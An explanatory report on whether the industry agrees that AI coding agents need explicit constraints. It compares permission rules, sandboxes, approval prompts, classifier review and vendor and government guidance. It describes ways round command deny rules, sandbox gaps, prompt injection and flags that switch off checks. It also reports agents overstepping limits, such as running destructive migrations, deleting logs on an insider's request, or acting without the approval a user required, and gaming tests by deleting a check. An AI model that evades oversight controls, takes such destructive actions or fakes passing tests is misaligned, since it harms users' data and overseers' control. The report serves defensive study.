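# Is there an industry consensus that autonomous AI agents must work under explicit constraints?

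## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can open files, run programs or send requests to other computers, then use the results to decide what to do next. People use agents most in software development, where well-known products include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

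As developers leave these agents to work alone for longer, a claim has spread that the industry now agrees agents must work under explicit constraints, not do whatever they can. Some vendors assert this outright. An explicit constraint is a limit on what an agent may do that someone has stated in advance, as text or as a technical control. The industry usually calls this arrangement bounded autonomy, in which the agent picks its own steps inside limits that people set. Whether the industry agrees depends a good deal on which limits people mean, and the limits differ enormously in what they stop.

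### What a coding agent does

The model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. Michael Bolin (2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls.

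Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of asking the agent to "fix the failing tests." (A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody scripts that order, and the agent can run any command that the developer could type.

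Now suppose the code belongs to an online shop, and the failing test checks that each order records its currency. The test fails because the database has no currency column. The right fix is a few lines of code and a change to a practice copy of the database. But the project's `.env` settings file also contains the password for the live database, which holds the customers' orders.

The agent could do damage in two ways. It could use the password to add the missing column to the live database, an operation programmers call a migration. Or it could run the tests while the project's settings point at the live database, and the tests could begin, as many do, by emptying the tables. Running tests is ordinary behavior for an agent, and AI Engineer's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide for practitioners, warns that tests can contact outside services with whatever credentials are available. Claude Code copies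 a file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't work for actions on remote databases.

### The limits an action meets

An instruction acts first, before the model has requested anything. The developer can type "don't touch the live database" into the conversation or write it in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which gives agents standing instructions for a project. A model that follows the instruction never requests the migration, but a model may not follow it. AI Engineer describes AGENTS.md as guidance, not enforcement. Instructions can also get lost. When a long session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may not survive. The instruction also does little to keep the tables from being emptied,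 because a model can break it by accident if it runs the tests without checking which database they connect to.

Once the model requests an action, the harness can check it against permission rules. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so a rule against the migration command holds even if the model has lost the instruction. The harness checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule.

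A rule for shell commands is weak because it matches the text of the command. In Anthropic's example, a rule that blocks `git push` does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. An agent that alters the table through a short script of its own would likewise get past a rule that names the migration tool. The tests are a worse problem, because many projects run them with `npm test`, which Anthropic gives as an example of a command trusted enough to allow without asking. If that command is allowed, nothing described so far stops the tests from emptying the live tables.

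When no rule decides whether an action is allowed, the harness can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse that one action. A developer who saw a migration addressed to the live database would presumably refuse it. But in Anthropic's sample, the prompt for the tests reads "Run the test suite", with `npm test` underneath. It doesn't mention a database, so almost anyone would approve it.

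Permission prompts also become less effective with use because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this as a danger of the company's own product. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani treats it as the typical failure of supervising an agent action by action. He adds that tired users then tend to give the agent far broader access than the work needs, which he calls "permission laundering."

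One answer to this is automated action review, in which a second model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, the reviewing model blocks production migrations by default, so it should stop the agent from altering the live database, provided the command and the conversation show that the database is live. Using the password should not trigger a block by itself, because Anthropic lists reading `.env` and sending credentials to the service they belong to among the actions the reviewer allows. The tests again run without review, since a command covered by a narrow allow rule normally never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

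These limits are all checks on a request, whereas a sandbox limits what a command can reach once it is running. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved network addresses. The operating system applies those limits to the command and to every program it starts. Unlike the earlier checks, a sandbox would catch the tests that emptied the tables. The live database's address isn't on the approved list, so when the tests try to reach it, the connection fails or the user is asked about an address that a test run has no reason to use.

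But the sandbox has gaps of its own:

- If the developer has already approved the database's address, because some other task needed it, both the migration and the tests go through.
- The default settings restrict writing much more than reading. The programming site Arrange Act Assert points out that a sandboxed command can still read password files, and recommends that users first turn on a newer setting that blocks them.
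- The sandbox covers only shell commands. Bolin says the same of Codex, where tools that the user plugs in from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. A plug-in that talks to the database directly is outside the fence.

It would be simpler not to give the agent the password. Anthropic does something similar in the cloud version of Claude Code, which keeps sensitive credentials such as signing keys outside the sandbox where the agent works.

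Human review comes last. The agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add code to the project, and a person reads it before merging it. According to AI Engineer, GitHub's coding agent cannot merge its own pull request. A reviewer can catch things that a sandbox would not, such as an agent making the test pass by deleting the check. But the reviewer reads the code after the agent has finished, so the pull request can look perfect even if the tests emptied the orders table an hour earlier.

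### How much people hand over

Developers differ in how many of these checks they do themselves. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro published a scale for this in a post titled *The Five Levels*, modelled on the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety agency issued in 2013. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in a short post about it, also titled *The Five Levels*, that the scale has six levels because it starts at zero.

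At level 0 the model works as an advanced autocomplete. At level 1 it writes routine snippets, and at level 2 it works alongside the developer, who still reviews every line. At level 3 the model writes most of the code and the developer reviews it full time. At level 4, as James Phoenix summarizes it in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, the developer writes a specification, leaves for twelve hours and comes back to see whether the tests pass. Level 5 is the "dark factory", which turns specifications into software without anyone reading the code. Shapiro says he knows a handful of people who work that way, and Willison describes one such team at the company StrongDM.

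Shapiro's evidence comes from the companies he has seen, so his scale can't be used to estimate how common each level is. It also measures only how much people delegate to agents, which reveals little about how well they constrain them. For example, a level 2 developer who keeps a live password in the project folder could have weaker constraints than a level 5 team that runs its agents in a sealed sandbox with invented customer data.

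### Three readings of the claim

"Agents must work under explicit constraints" can mean at least three things, and people who repeat the sentence rarely say which.

On the minimal reading, agents should have some stated limits. One line in a context file is enough to satisfy it.

On the enforcement reading, software outside the model must enforce those limits, so that they hold whether or not the model complies. Deny rules and sandboxes qualify. Automated action review also qualifies, but less clearly, because the enforcing software relies on another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

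On the approval reading, a person must approve consequential actions or review the result before anyone uses it. Automated review doesn't meet this requirement, because its purpose is to spare the person the decision.

Someone can consistently accept the minimal reading and reject the approval reading. Anthropic partly rejected the approval reading in 2025, when it reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use and presented this as a gain in safety as well as speed. The figure is the company's own and measures prompts rather than accidents. The reasoning is that a firm boundary protects users better than frequent prompts they have stopped reading. This supports enforcing limits instead of approving every action, but it doesn't argue against reviewing the finished code, which is the other half of the approval reading. A level 5 team gives up that review as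 well, and could still sincerely agree that agents need limits.

Conversely, a team that reads every line before merging, but gives its agent an open command line and the live password, satisfies the approval reading because a person reviews the result, but fails the enforcement reading. So the approval reading isn't just a stricter version of the enforcement reading, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

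The claim rejects unlimited freedom, which taken literally would mean an agent with access to every tool, password and network connection, no task to confine it, and nobody entitled to stop it. Products don't offer this. The closest option in Claude Code is the bypassPermissions mode, which users can start with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks, but Anthropic says that deny rules still block actions and tells users to run it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

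Very few people, then, are defending unlimited freedom for agents, and a company can sign a statement against it without changing how it works. The bank whose staff approve every command can sign, and so can the start-up whose agents merge code overnight. The minimal reading probably describes what the industry believes, but it doesn't help the shop's developer decide whether the agent should be able to see that password.

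### What would count as a consensus

The claim is worth making only if the industry agrees on something that a reasonable person in the field could reject. Supporting it requires evidence on four questions.

Whether there is a consensus depends on what share of the industry agrees. Elyson De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, analysed talks, essays, posts and research papers and concluded that the field is heading for "bounded autonomy inside engineered control loops", which is close to the claim itself. But De La Cruz chose the material to illuminate the subject rather than to represent the profession, and says the purpose was not to count how many people agree. The study is decent evidence that influential people can put the view into words, but it can't show what share of developers hold it.

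The claim can be read in more than one way, and only specific questions can distinguish the readings. Nearly all developers would presumably agree that agents should have guardrails, but they could disagree about whether a person must approve each change to a database or whether a sandbox must be on before the agent starts.

Agreement counts for more when people reach it independently. If ten companies copy the same sentence from one standard, that is closer to one opinion than to ten. A vendor that sells permission controls also has a reason to say that agents need them, and the people whose statements De La Cruz studied include Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Such people may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from someone with nothing to sell.

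Another test is whether developers act on this belief. Approval fatigue is a reason to expect a gap between belief and behaviour. A developer can believe that a person should approve every consequential action and still press "yes" forty times in an afternoon without reading. Behaviour must also be interpreted carefully, because many people keep a product's default settings. If a sandbox is on only by default, that is evidence of what the vendor thinks, and the user may never have considered the question.

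## What vendors, industry bodies and governments have said

No organisation speaks for everyone who builds or sells agents. Three documents published between April and July 2026 come closest to a collective statement on whether agents must work under explicit constraints.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so its members include the companies behind Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's coding agent. The Forum based the brief on discussions with security experts inside and outside its membership, and calls it preliminary. The Forum issued the brief in its own name, and the member companies did not sign it.

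A wider group contributed to a report on a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, who all took part as individuals. The "consensus" in the title concerns what researchers should study. The advice on agents is in a companion report, which sets out ten principles:

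- least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs
- traceable identity
- auditability
- testing before deployment
- resistance to attack
- stability when several agents interact
- checks that a running agent still behaves as it did when tested
- interruptibility
- legible decisions
- human oversight

Casper and Mindermann call these findings exploratory and warn that agreement on agents is "thinner" than in more established areas of AI risk.

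The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the governments' text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) introduced it on 30 April as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. These agencies are not part of the industry, so their guidance is evidence of what governments tell developers and customers, who may not agree with it.

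### Limits outside the model

The Forum examines agents layer by layer. At the model layer, some developers train the model to prioritize security and to rank its instructions, so that it can resolve conflicts between the developer's standing instructions and text from a user or a web page. Reading "explicit constraints" as enforced limits depends on the other layers.

The Forum recommends surrounding the model with what it calls deterministic controls, which apply fixed rules rather than relying on a model's judgement. They include sandboxes, limits on file and network access, permission to use a tool for one task only, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Developers can add classifiers, which are models trained to spot attacks, but these only make attacks less likely to succeed.

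The Forum also calls the harness a natural place to monitor, log and block actions. One harness check stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can trick the agent into putting stolen data in an address. Some developers offer a directory of vetted tools and let users test others in a sandbox before connecting them to real data.

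Most of these measures guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In the Forum's example, a stranger sends an email with instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The strictest defence the Forum describes, a design called CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules to it. If the user asks for a summary of the stranger's email, the software handles the hidden instructions as text to summarise and can't run them as commands.

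Meta has proposed a simpler defence, which is never to give an agent all three parts of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak secrets to anyone who can get it to read their text. The online shop's agent would have all three if it could read the live database, look up error messages on the web and send requests to any address.

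The Forum concludes that security "should not rely on detection alone" and that limits outside the agent's reasoning remain valuable. This mildly supports the enforcement reading, but much of the brief describes what "some developers" have done. The Forum recommends restricting an agent to what it strictly needs, but adds that this may make the agent less useful and that deployers should weigh that loss against the added security.

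The government agencies are firmer, telling organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They recommend written "do-not-do" rules, along with deny lists, isolated environments, constraints that an agent cannot override, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. One of their scenarios shows why written rules aren't enough. A company gives broad permission to write files to an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them.

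In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to ensure that agents work "within clearly defined objectives and constraints", which is close to the wording of the claim.

Casper and Mindermann call least privilege "one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus" on agents. Part of their evidence is guidance from governments. Singapore's framework tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's industry ministry tells deployers not to let agents run with administrator privileges. The rest is what developers have published, including the four best-known American ones:

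- **OpenAI** argues that some actions should be off limits to an agent entirely, and that others should need fresh permission from a person.
- **Google** argues that permissions should change with the task and with what the user wants, instead of being set once.
- **Anthropic** advises customers who let Claude operate a computer to run it in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.
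- **Microsoft** wants several controls on how agents read and write their stored memory, where a planted instruction could otherwise influence later tasks.

All four favour limits outside the model. They differ on where to put them, partly because they are describing different products.

Interruptibility also belongs with enforced constraints, because a stop button that works only if the model obeys it is just another instruction. Casper and Mindermann define interruptibility as a person's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. OpenAI and Huawei both rule out agents that can block their own shutdown, and a framework from IBM adds intermediate steps, such as slowing down an agent's tool calls, before a final kill switch. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. If the shop's tests have emptied the orders table, the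 developer needs a backup. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI therefore also call for ways to roll back an agent's actions.

### When a person has to approve

All three texts call for human approval of some actions, but not of every action. The Forum wants users to confirm "high-stakes or irreversible actions". Casper and Mindermann say approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks, so people should decide at set points instead. They cite the Singapore government's list of what should trigger a decision: high-stakes choices, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

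The agencies want approval before any high-impact action, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. For high-stakes actions, they also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a person approves.

The list is hard to apply to coding agents. Read literally, "network egress" would cover requesting a software package from the internet, which coding agents do all the time. The shop's developer should worry about deletion of critical records, but as with the prompt for `npm test`, approval helps only if something recognises the deletion in advance.

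The same texts also question how well approval works. The Forum warns that prompts may create "the illusion of oversight" if users click through them. Casper and Mindermann summarise submissions to the US standards agency NIST in which Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. OpenAI used a graded system in Operator, its agent for using websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

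Casper and Mindermann, the agencies and the Forum all treat today's approval requirements as open to change. Casper and Mindermann want organisations to relax them as agents prove reliable. The agencies recommend widening agents' access in phases and reducing it after failures. The Forum expects that people may eventually step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions, while routine steps run automatically.

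These sources agree on a weaker version of the approval reading, in which a person approves the most important actions until the agent has earned more trust. They say less about the other half of that reading, human review of the result. Neither the Forum nor the agencies mention merging code, which is when software teams usually do their review.

### How far the texts agree

| Text | Limits it names | Enforcement outside the model | Human approval | Binding? |
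|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Only the access strictly needed; sandboxes; file and network limits; vetted tools | Favours it, weighed against usability | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | No |
| Casper and Mindermann | Least privilege that follows the task; isolation; reliable shutdown | Yes, for access and shutdown | At set points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions | No |
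| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No broad access; low-risk tasks only; deny lists; isolation | Yes, with constraints agents cannot override | Before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records | No |

Agreement among the texts is strongest on enforced limits to what an agent can access. Such limits go beyond the minimal reading of "explicit constraints", and a reasonable person could reject them, for instance by arguing that a well-trained model with good instructions doesn't need them.

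The agencies and the Forum agree less on what agents should be used for. The agencies advise keeping agents away from sensitive work and putting risk containment ahead of efficiency. The Forum says that users who are more skilled and tolerant of risk are better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. The agencies' advice would rule out using an agent on the shop's live orders, while under the Forum's, a developer who understands the danger might reasonably decide to use one.

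The texts also identify unsolved problems. The Forum would like agents to receive each permission only when they need it and lose it straight afterwards, but says this is hard to reconcile with recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. It also lists monitoring that respects privacy, ways to establish an agent's identity, and standard tests of reliability and resistance to attack as open problems. Casper and Mindermann add groups of interacting agents, agents that improve themselves, risky third-party tools, and liability. They do not cover agents that pursue the wrong goals while working as built. The agencies say that current security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". The texts therefore recommend constraints without a reliable way yet to measure whether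 they work.

None of the three is binding. The agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite, but their document is guidance, with a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. The EU's AI Act is legally binding and requires AI systems to be interruptible, but only those it classes as high-risk. Some Chinese developers have made commitments through the country's AI industry alliance, including a promise to alert users to an agent's critical operations, though this is not the same as asking for their approval. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weak evidence because it is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board committees rather than what a customer's agent may do.

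The three texts also overlap, so they should not be counted as three independent sources. Casper and Mindermann's report takes part of its list of hazards from the agencies' guidance, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on its steering committee. Much of the report's evidence comes from documents by the Forum's member companies, which the Forum also cites. The Chinese sources are probably more independent. When a Chinese ministry and American developers both tell people to restrict an agent's privileges, they are less likely to be repeating each other, though they may all be drawing on the same long-standing principle of computer security.

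### Companies that say the consensus exists

Some companies go further and say the matter is settled in practice. The database company MongoDB writes in *The Case for Bounded Autonomy* (2026) that organisations getting agents into production "have stopped chasing full autonomy entirely". It cites no survey or other source. Its one example is a building materials company that chose to remain anonymous and built its agents with MongoDB's software. The post ends by recommending that software and a partner's.

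MongoDB's argument doesn't fit well with an industry consensus. MongoDB begins its post by blaming the industry's "obsession with full autonomy" for the failure of agent projects, and says many developers are still pushing towards it. If so, the industry is divided, and MongoDB is describing the part it thinks has succeeded. It also presents bounded autonomy as a stage on the way to "fuller autonomy", so even the firms it praises may intend to remove many of the limits later.

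The post treats software as the safe case, where the worst outcome is bad code that a reviewer catches, but the emptying of the shop's orders table is a counterexample.

Hingel (2026) makes a more specific claim in *From Assisted to Autonomous*, written for Augment Code, which sells a platform for running coding agents. She writes that agents can now handle well-scoped work up to the pull request and respond to reviewers' comments, but that a person still has to approve the merge. In support, she cites a "practitioner consensus" that developer review, testing and security review remain necessary before merging. Her source for this consensus is Tembo, which also sells a service for running coding agents.

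Following the citation further doesn't lead to any practitioners. The sentence Hingel quotes, which she dates to April 2026, does not appear in a later version of Tembo's *Autonomous Coding Agents in 2026*, and she may have taken it from an earlier version or a different page. Tembo does recommend that a person approve changes before they are merged, and calls this the reliable pattern in 2026, but it offers no survey showing that developers agree. It also says that in the communities where engineers run agents, "everyone discusses capability, almost nobody discusses control". Tembo doesn't name those communities, so this claim is no better supported than the claimed consensus, but the two are hard to reconcile.

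Hingel offers stronger evidence than the quotation. She reports that five products, among them GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Devin, all require human approval before an agent's work reaches production. Datadog, which makes one of the five, states that its agent proposes changes and engineers decide what to merge. If she is right, vendors agree on where to place the last check, which is more specific than anything in the Forum's brief. But this agreement concerns how vendors design and describe their products, not how customers use them. A customer can connect an agent to a system that merges code automatically, and the StrongDM team that Willison described works without anyone reading the code.

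All three companies sell products that reduce the dangers they describe. MongoDB sells storage for the records that agents leave behind, Augment sells approval checkpoints, and Tembo says it built its service around an approval gate. Hingel's table of risks lists Augment's platform as a safeguard. The advice may still be sound, but even twenty posts like these would mostly be evidence of a market for agent controls.

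The large model developers have more mixed incentives. Limits can make an agent slower and less useful, and so less appealing, which makes a developer's recommendation of them somewhat more credible. But developers also want to reassure cautious customers. The Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and says that possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. That is true, but it also suits the companies that would otherwise take more of the blame.

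The largest Western developers, several governments and a number of smaller vendors all say that agents need limits, usually including some that the model cannot override. Their public statements are fairly good evidence of what they profess, but do not establish whether they or their customers apply those limits. Casper and Mindermann give one reason for doubt, writing that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods.

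## What coding agents allow by default

Default settings are usually better evidence of what a vendor believes than its publications are. Many users never change the defaults, so the vendor has to answer for whatever an agent does under them. Each extra check also makes the product slower to use, so a vendor that keeps one presumably thinks it necessary. The absence of a check is weaker evidence that the vendor thinks it unnecessary, because a vendor may drop a check it still thinks useful if customers dislike it enough.

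The table compares the agents of five developers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes Codex, Copilot CLI, Cursor and Aider as of April 2026, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) covers Codex's approval settings in May and June. Vendors change these settings often, so each row has a date.

| Agent | Main limits | How the limits can change | As of |
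|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews most shell commands and network requests; a sandbox can confine shell commands | `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly all checks | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | The user approves actions; the agent works in a container without network access | Auto-review replaces the user's approval; `danger-full-access` lifts the sandbox's limits | April–June 2026 |
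| GitHub's agents | The coding agent cannot merge its own pull request | In Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, flags allow chosen tools for a whole session | 2026 |
| Cursor | Rules files, which the model may ignore, and administrators' policies, which software enforces | Administrators can narrow access as well as widen it | April 2026 |
| Aider (open source) | No sandbox | The developer has to supply any isolation | April 2026 |

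Codex runs code in an isolated container, while Aider runs it with the same access as the developer's own terminal. Wang and colleagues call Codex's approach safe but obstructive, and Aider's frictionless but prone to incidents. In the online shop, tests run by Codex could not have reached a live database on another server, but tests run by Aider could have if the developer's terminal had access to it.

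According to Anthropic, Claude Code can push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, without asking. The reviewing model blocks force pushes, which overwrite a project's history. It also stops the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving its own pull requests, and switching off the project's automated checks. A team that accepts code only through pull requests therefore keeps its human reviewer, but if the repository allows direct pushes to the main branch, the agent can put code there without human review. It is up to the team to prevent this by protecting the branch or adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask before pushing.

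Removing the checks altogether takes some effort. To use `bypassPermissions`, a user must enable it at launch and accept responsibility in a warning dialog. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with root privileges, which give unlimited control of the computer, unless it detects a sandbox. Even in this mode, it normally asks before a command deletes the user's home directory, and in the terminal it denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic has since added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes that last prompt too.

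Claude has less freedom here than its user. By default, the reviewing model blocks it from launching another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox.

### What 21 products had in common

The five agents above may not be representative. Wang and colleagues surveyed a wider set of 21 agent products, including computer-use and enterprise agents as well as coding agents, along with 26 security plug-ins and 59 academic papers. They grouped the ways a person can take part in an agent's security decisions into five kinds and counted how many products offered each.

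| Mechanism | What it involves | Products (of 21) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | A person sets which folders, networks or services the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | A person approves or refuses actions as they come up | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | A person writes rules, in anything from plain English to code | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | A person marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
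| Intent anchoring | A model checks each action against the task the person gave | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the industry has converged on keeping people involved, because every product relied on at least one of the first three mechanisms. They treat this as a natural experiment, since companies and open-source projects built the products independently. This is the best evidence so far for an industry-wide practice, though competitors can read one another's documentation and copy features.

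The conclusion goes further than the numbers support, because they record only whether a product offers a mechanism, not whether it is on by default or whether anyone uses it. Even in April 2026, six of the 21 products had no runtime approval. The policy row also counts instructions together with enforced constraints. Wang and colleagues found no enforcement beyond the model's own compliance in 5 of the 14 policy layers, including CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rules files.

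How reliably a rule constrains an agent depends partly on who writes it. End users mostly write plain-language instructions, which the model may not follow, while developers and administrators write configuration files and code that other software enforces. Users who can't program or lack administrator rights therefore tend to get the weakest kind of limit.

An agent's permissions also tend to expand over time, because each click on "always allow" adds to them. Wang and colleagues found that only two products, Cursor (through administrators' policies) and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, had any way to narrow an agent's scope again. Michael and Roesner, however, count the ability to change permissions later as a strength of commercial agents. They studied different products and used a looser test than Wang and colleagues, so the two findings could both be right.

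The zero for intent anchoring is the least convincing number. Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March, and its reviewing model does roughly what the category describes, comparing the agent's actions with what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues may have defined the category narrowly or missed the feature. Either way, their statement that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe was already doubtful when they wrote it, because auto mode relies on a model alone when no rule covers an action.

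### Constant prompts or a reviewer nobody can see

Michael and Roesner studied permissions from the user's side. They read 21 proposals for permission systems, nearly all of them academic papers. In late May and early June 2026, they also tried out five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex, the only coding agent of the five.

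Each proposal pursues at least one of three aims. Twelve try to reduce the user's work, for instance by predicting the permissions a task needs. Eleven state their rules in a formal language that a computer can check. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, through ordinary code or by asking the user, without relying on a model's output. No proposal achieves all three aims, and the commercial agents largely fall short on each.

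The commercial agents offered a choice between extremes. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that needed a permission, and the user couldn't approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, the user couldn't set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required.

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request was marked as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner infer that a model sometimes reviews such actions without telling the user, who can turn this off only by blocking the tool. They couldn't inspect the product's internals, so this explanation is a guess.

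Codex's Auto-review is an explicit setting, off by default, which users can turn on or off at any time. When it is on, a model approves or refuses actions in the user's place for every tool in the session, so a developer can't delegate routine commands to it while personally approving the use of a database tool. Claude Code's auto mode allows this, because it still prompts the user when a rule requires it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so these details may have changed.

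### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code starts with the user's permission rules but suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. These include rules that allow every Python command, because an agent can do almost anything with a Python script, and rules that allow any shell command or any script that a package manager can run. Claude Code restores the suspended rules when the user leaves auto mode.

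Claude Code still applies the shop developer's rule for `npm test` because the rule is narrow enough. If the rule covered all the project's npm scripts, Claude Code would ignore it and send the test command to the reviewing model. That review might not help much, since the command would still look like an ordinary test run.

Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further review. But it generally sends a write to the reviewing model, even if an allow rule covers it, when the file could change how the agent or the developer's computer behaves. Such files include Git's settings, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and Claude Code's own configuration.

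Nearly everything else goes to a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. By default this is Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent uses. It sees the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's past actions, apart from simple lookups. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out the results of those actions, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans the results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

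Anthropic has been moving the review of Claude Code's actions to its own servers. If the server doesn't return a verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

The user's messages can change whether an action is allowed. "Don't push" blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, although the ban can be lost if a summary of a long session omits it. Permission has to be more specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch.

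Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, however the user words the request. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Users can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. In a scripted run with no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent continues with the task.

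### How the default changed in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative" and offered auto mode to Team plan customers as a research preview. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published on 25 March, acknowledged approval fatigue but still described asking the user as a default that "keeps users safe". In the first week of June, Anthropic also let customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud opt in to auto mode (Anthropic release notes, 2026).

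On 7 August Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. It now argued that automated review was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts. Enterprise customers, and those using the API or a cloud provider, kept the old default while their administrators reviewed the change, but Anthropic planned to move them within about a month.

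Anthropic has since made that move with Claude Code, though perhaps not on that schedule. From version 2.1.283, it lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every provider and every plan, including Enterprise. Organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health records, still start in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions. The reason may be more legal than technical. In other organisations, administrators can turn auto mode off for all their users.

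Anthropic said in an update on 22 October that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the next week. It said Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

Later changes have tightened some defaults and loosened others. Since version 2.1.302, scripted runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval if no one has arranged for it. Before that, some of these runs could start in auto mode. But on 9 November Anthropic loosened the rules for mods, which are extensions that Claude can write for Claude Code. In auto mode, the mods Claude writes now switch on without a prompt. Actions that a mod takes no longer produce a prompt either, even if the user has a rule that requires one, although deny rules still apply.

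### Whether the new default loosens control

Auto mode keeps an enforced constraint but largely abandons the approval reading, since most actions now run without anyone looking at them first.

Users still have to approve some actions. A user who wants a force push has to request it explicitly, which amounts to approving a dangerous action in advance. The Frontier Model Forum and the government agencies recommended similar approval for high-impact actions, but the agencies wanted people to decide which actions count as high-impact. In auto mode, Anthropic writes the list, and a model determines whether a particular command belongs on it.

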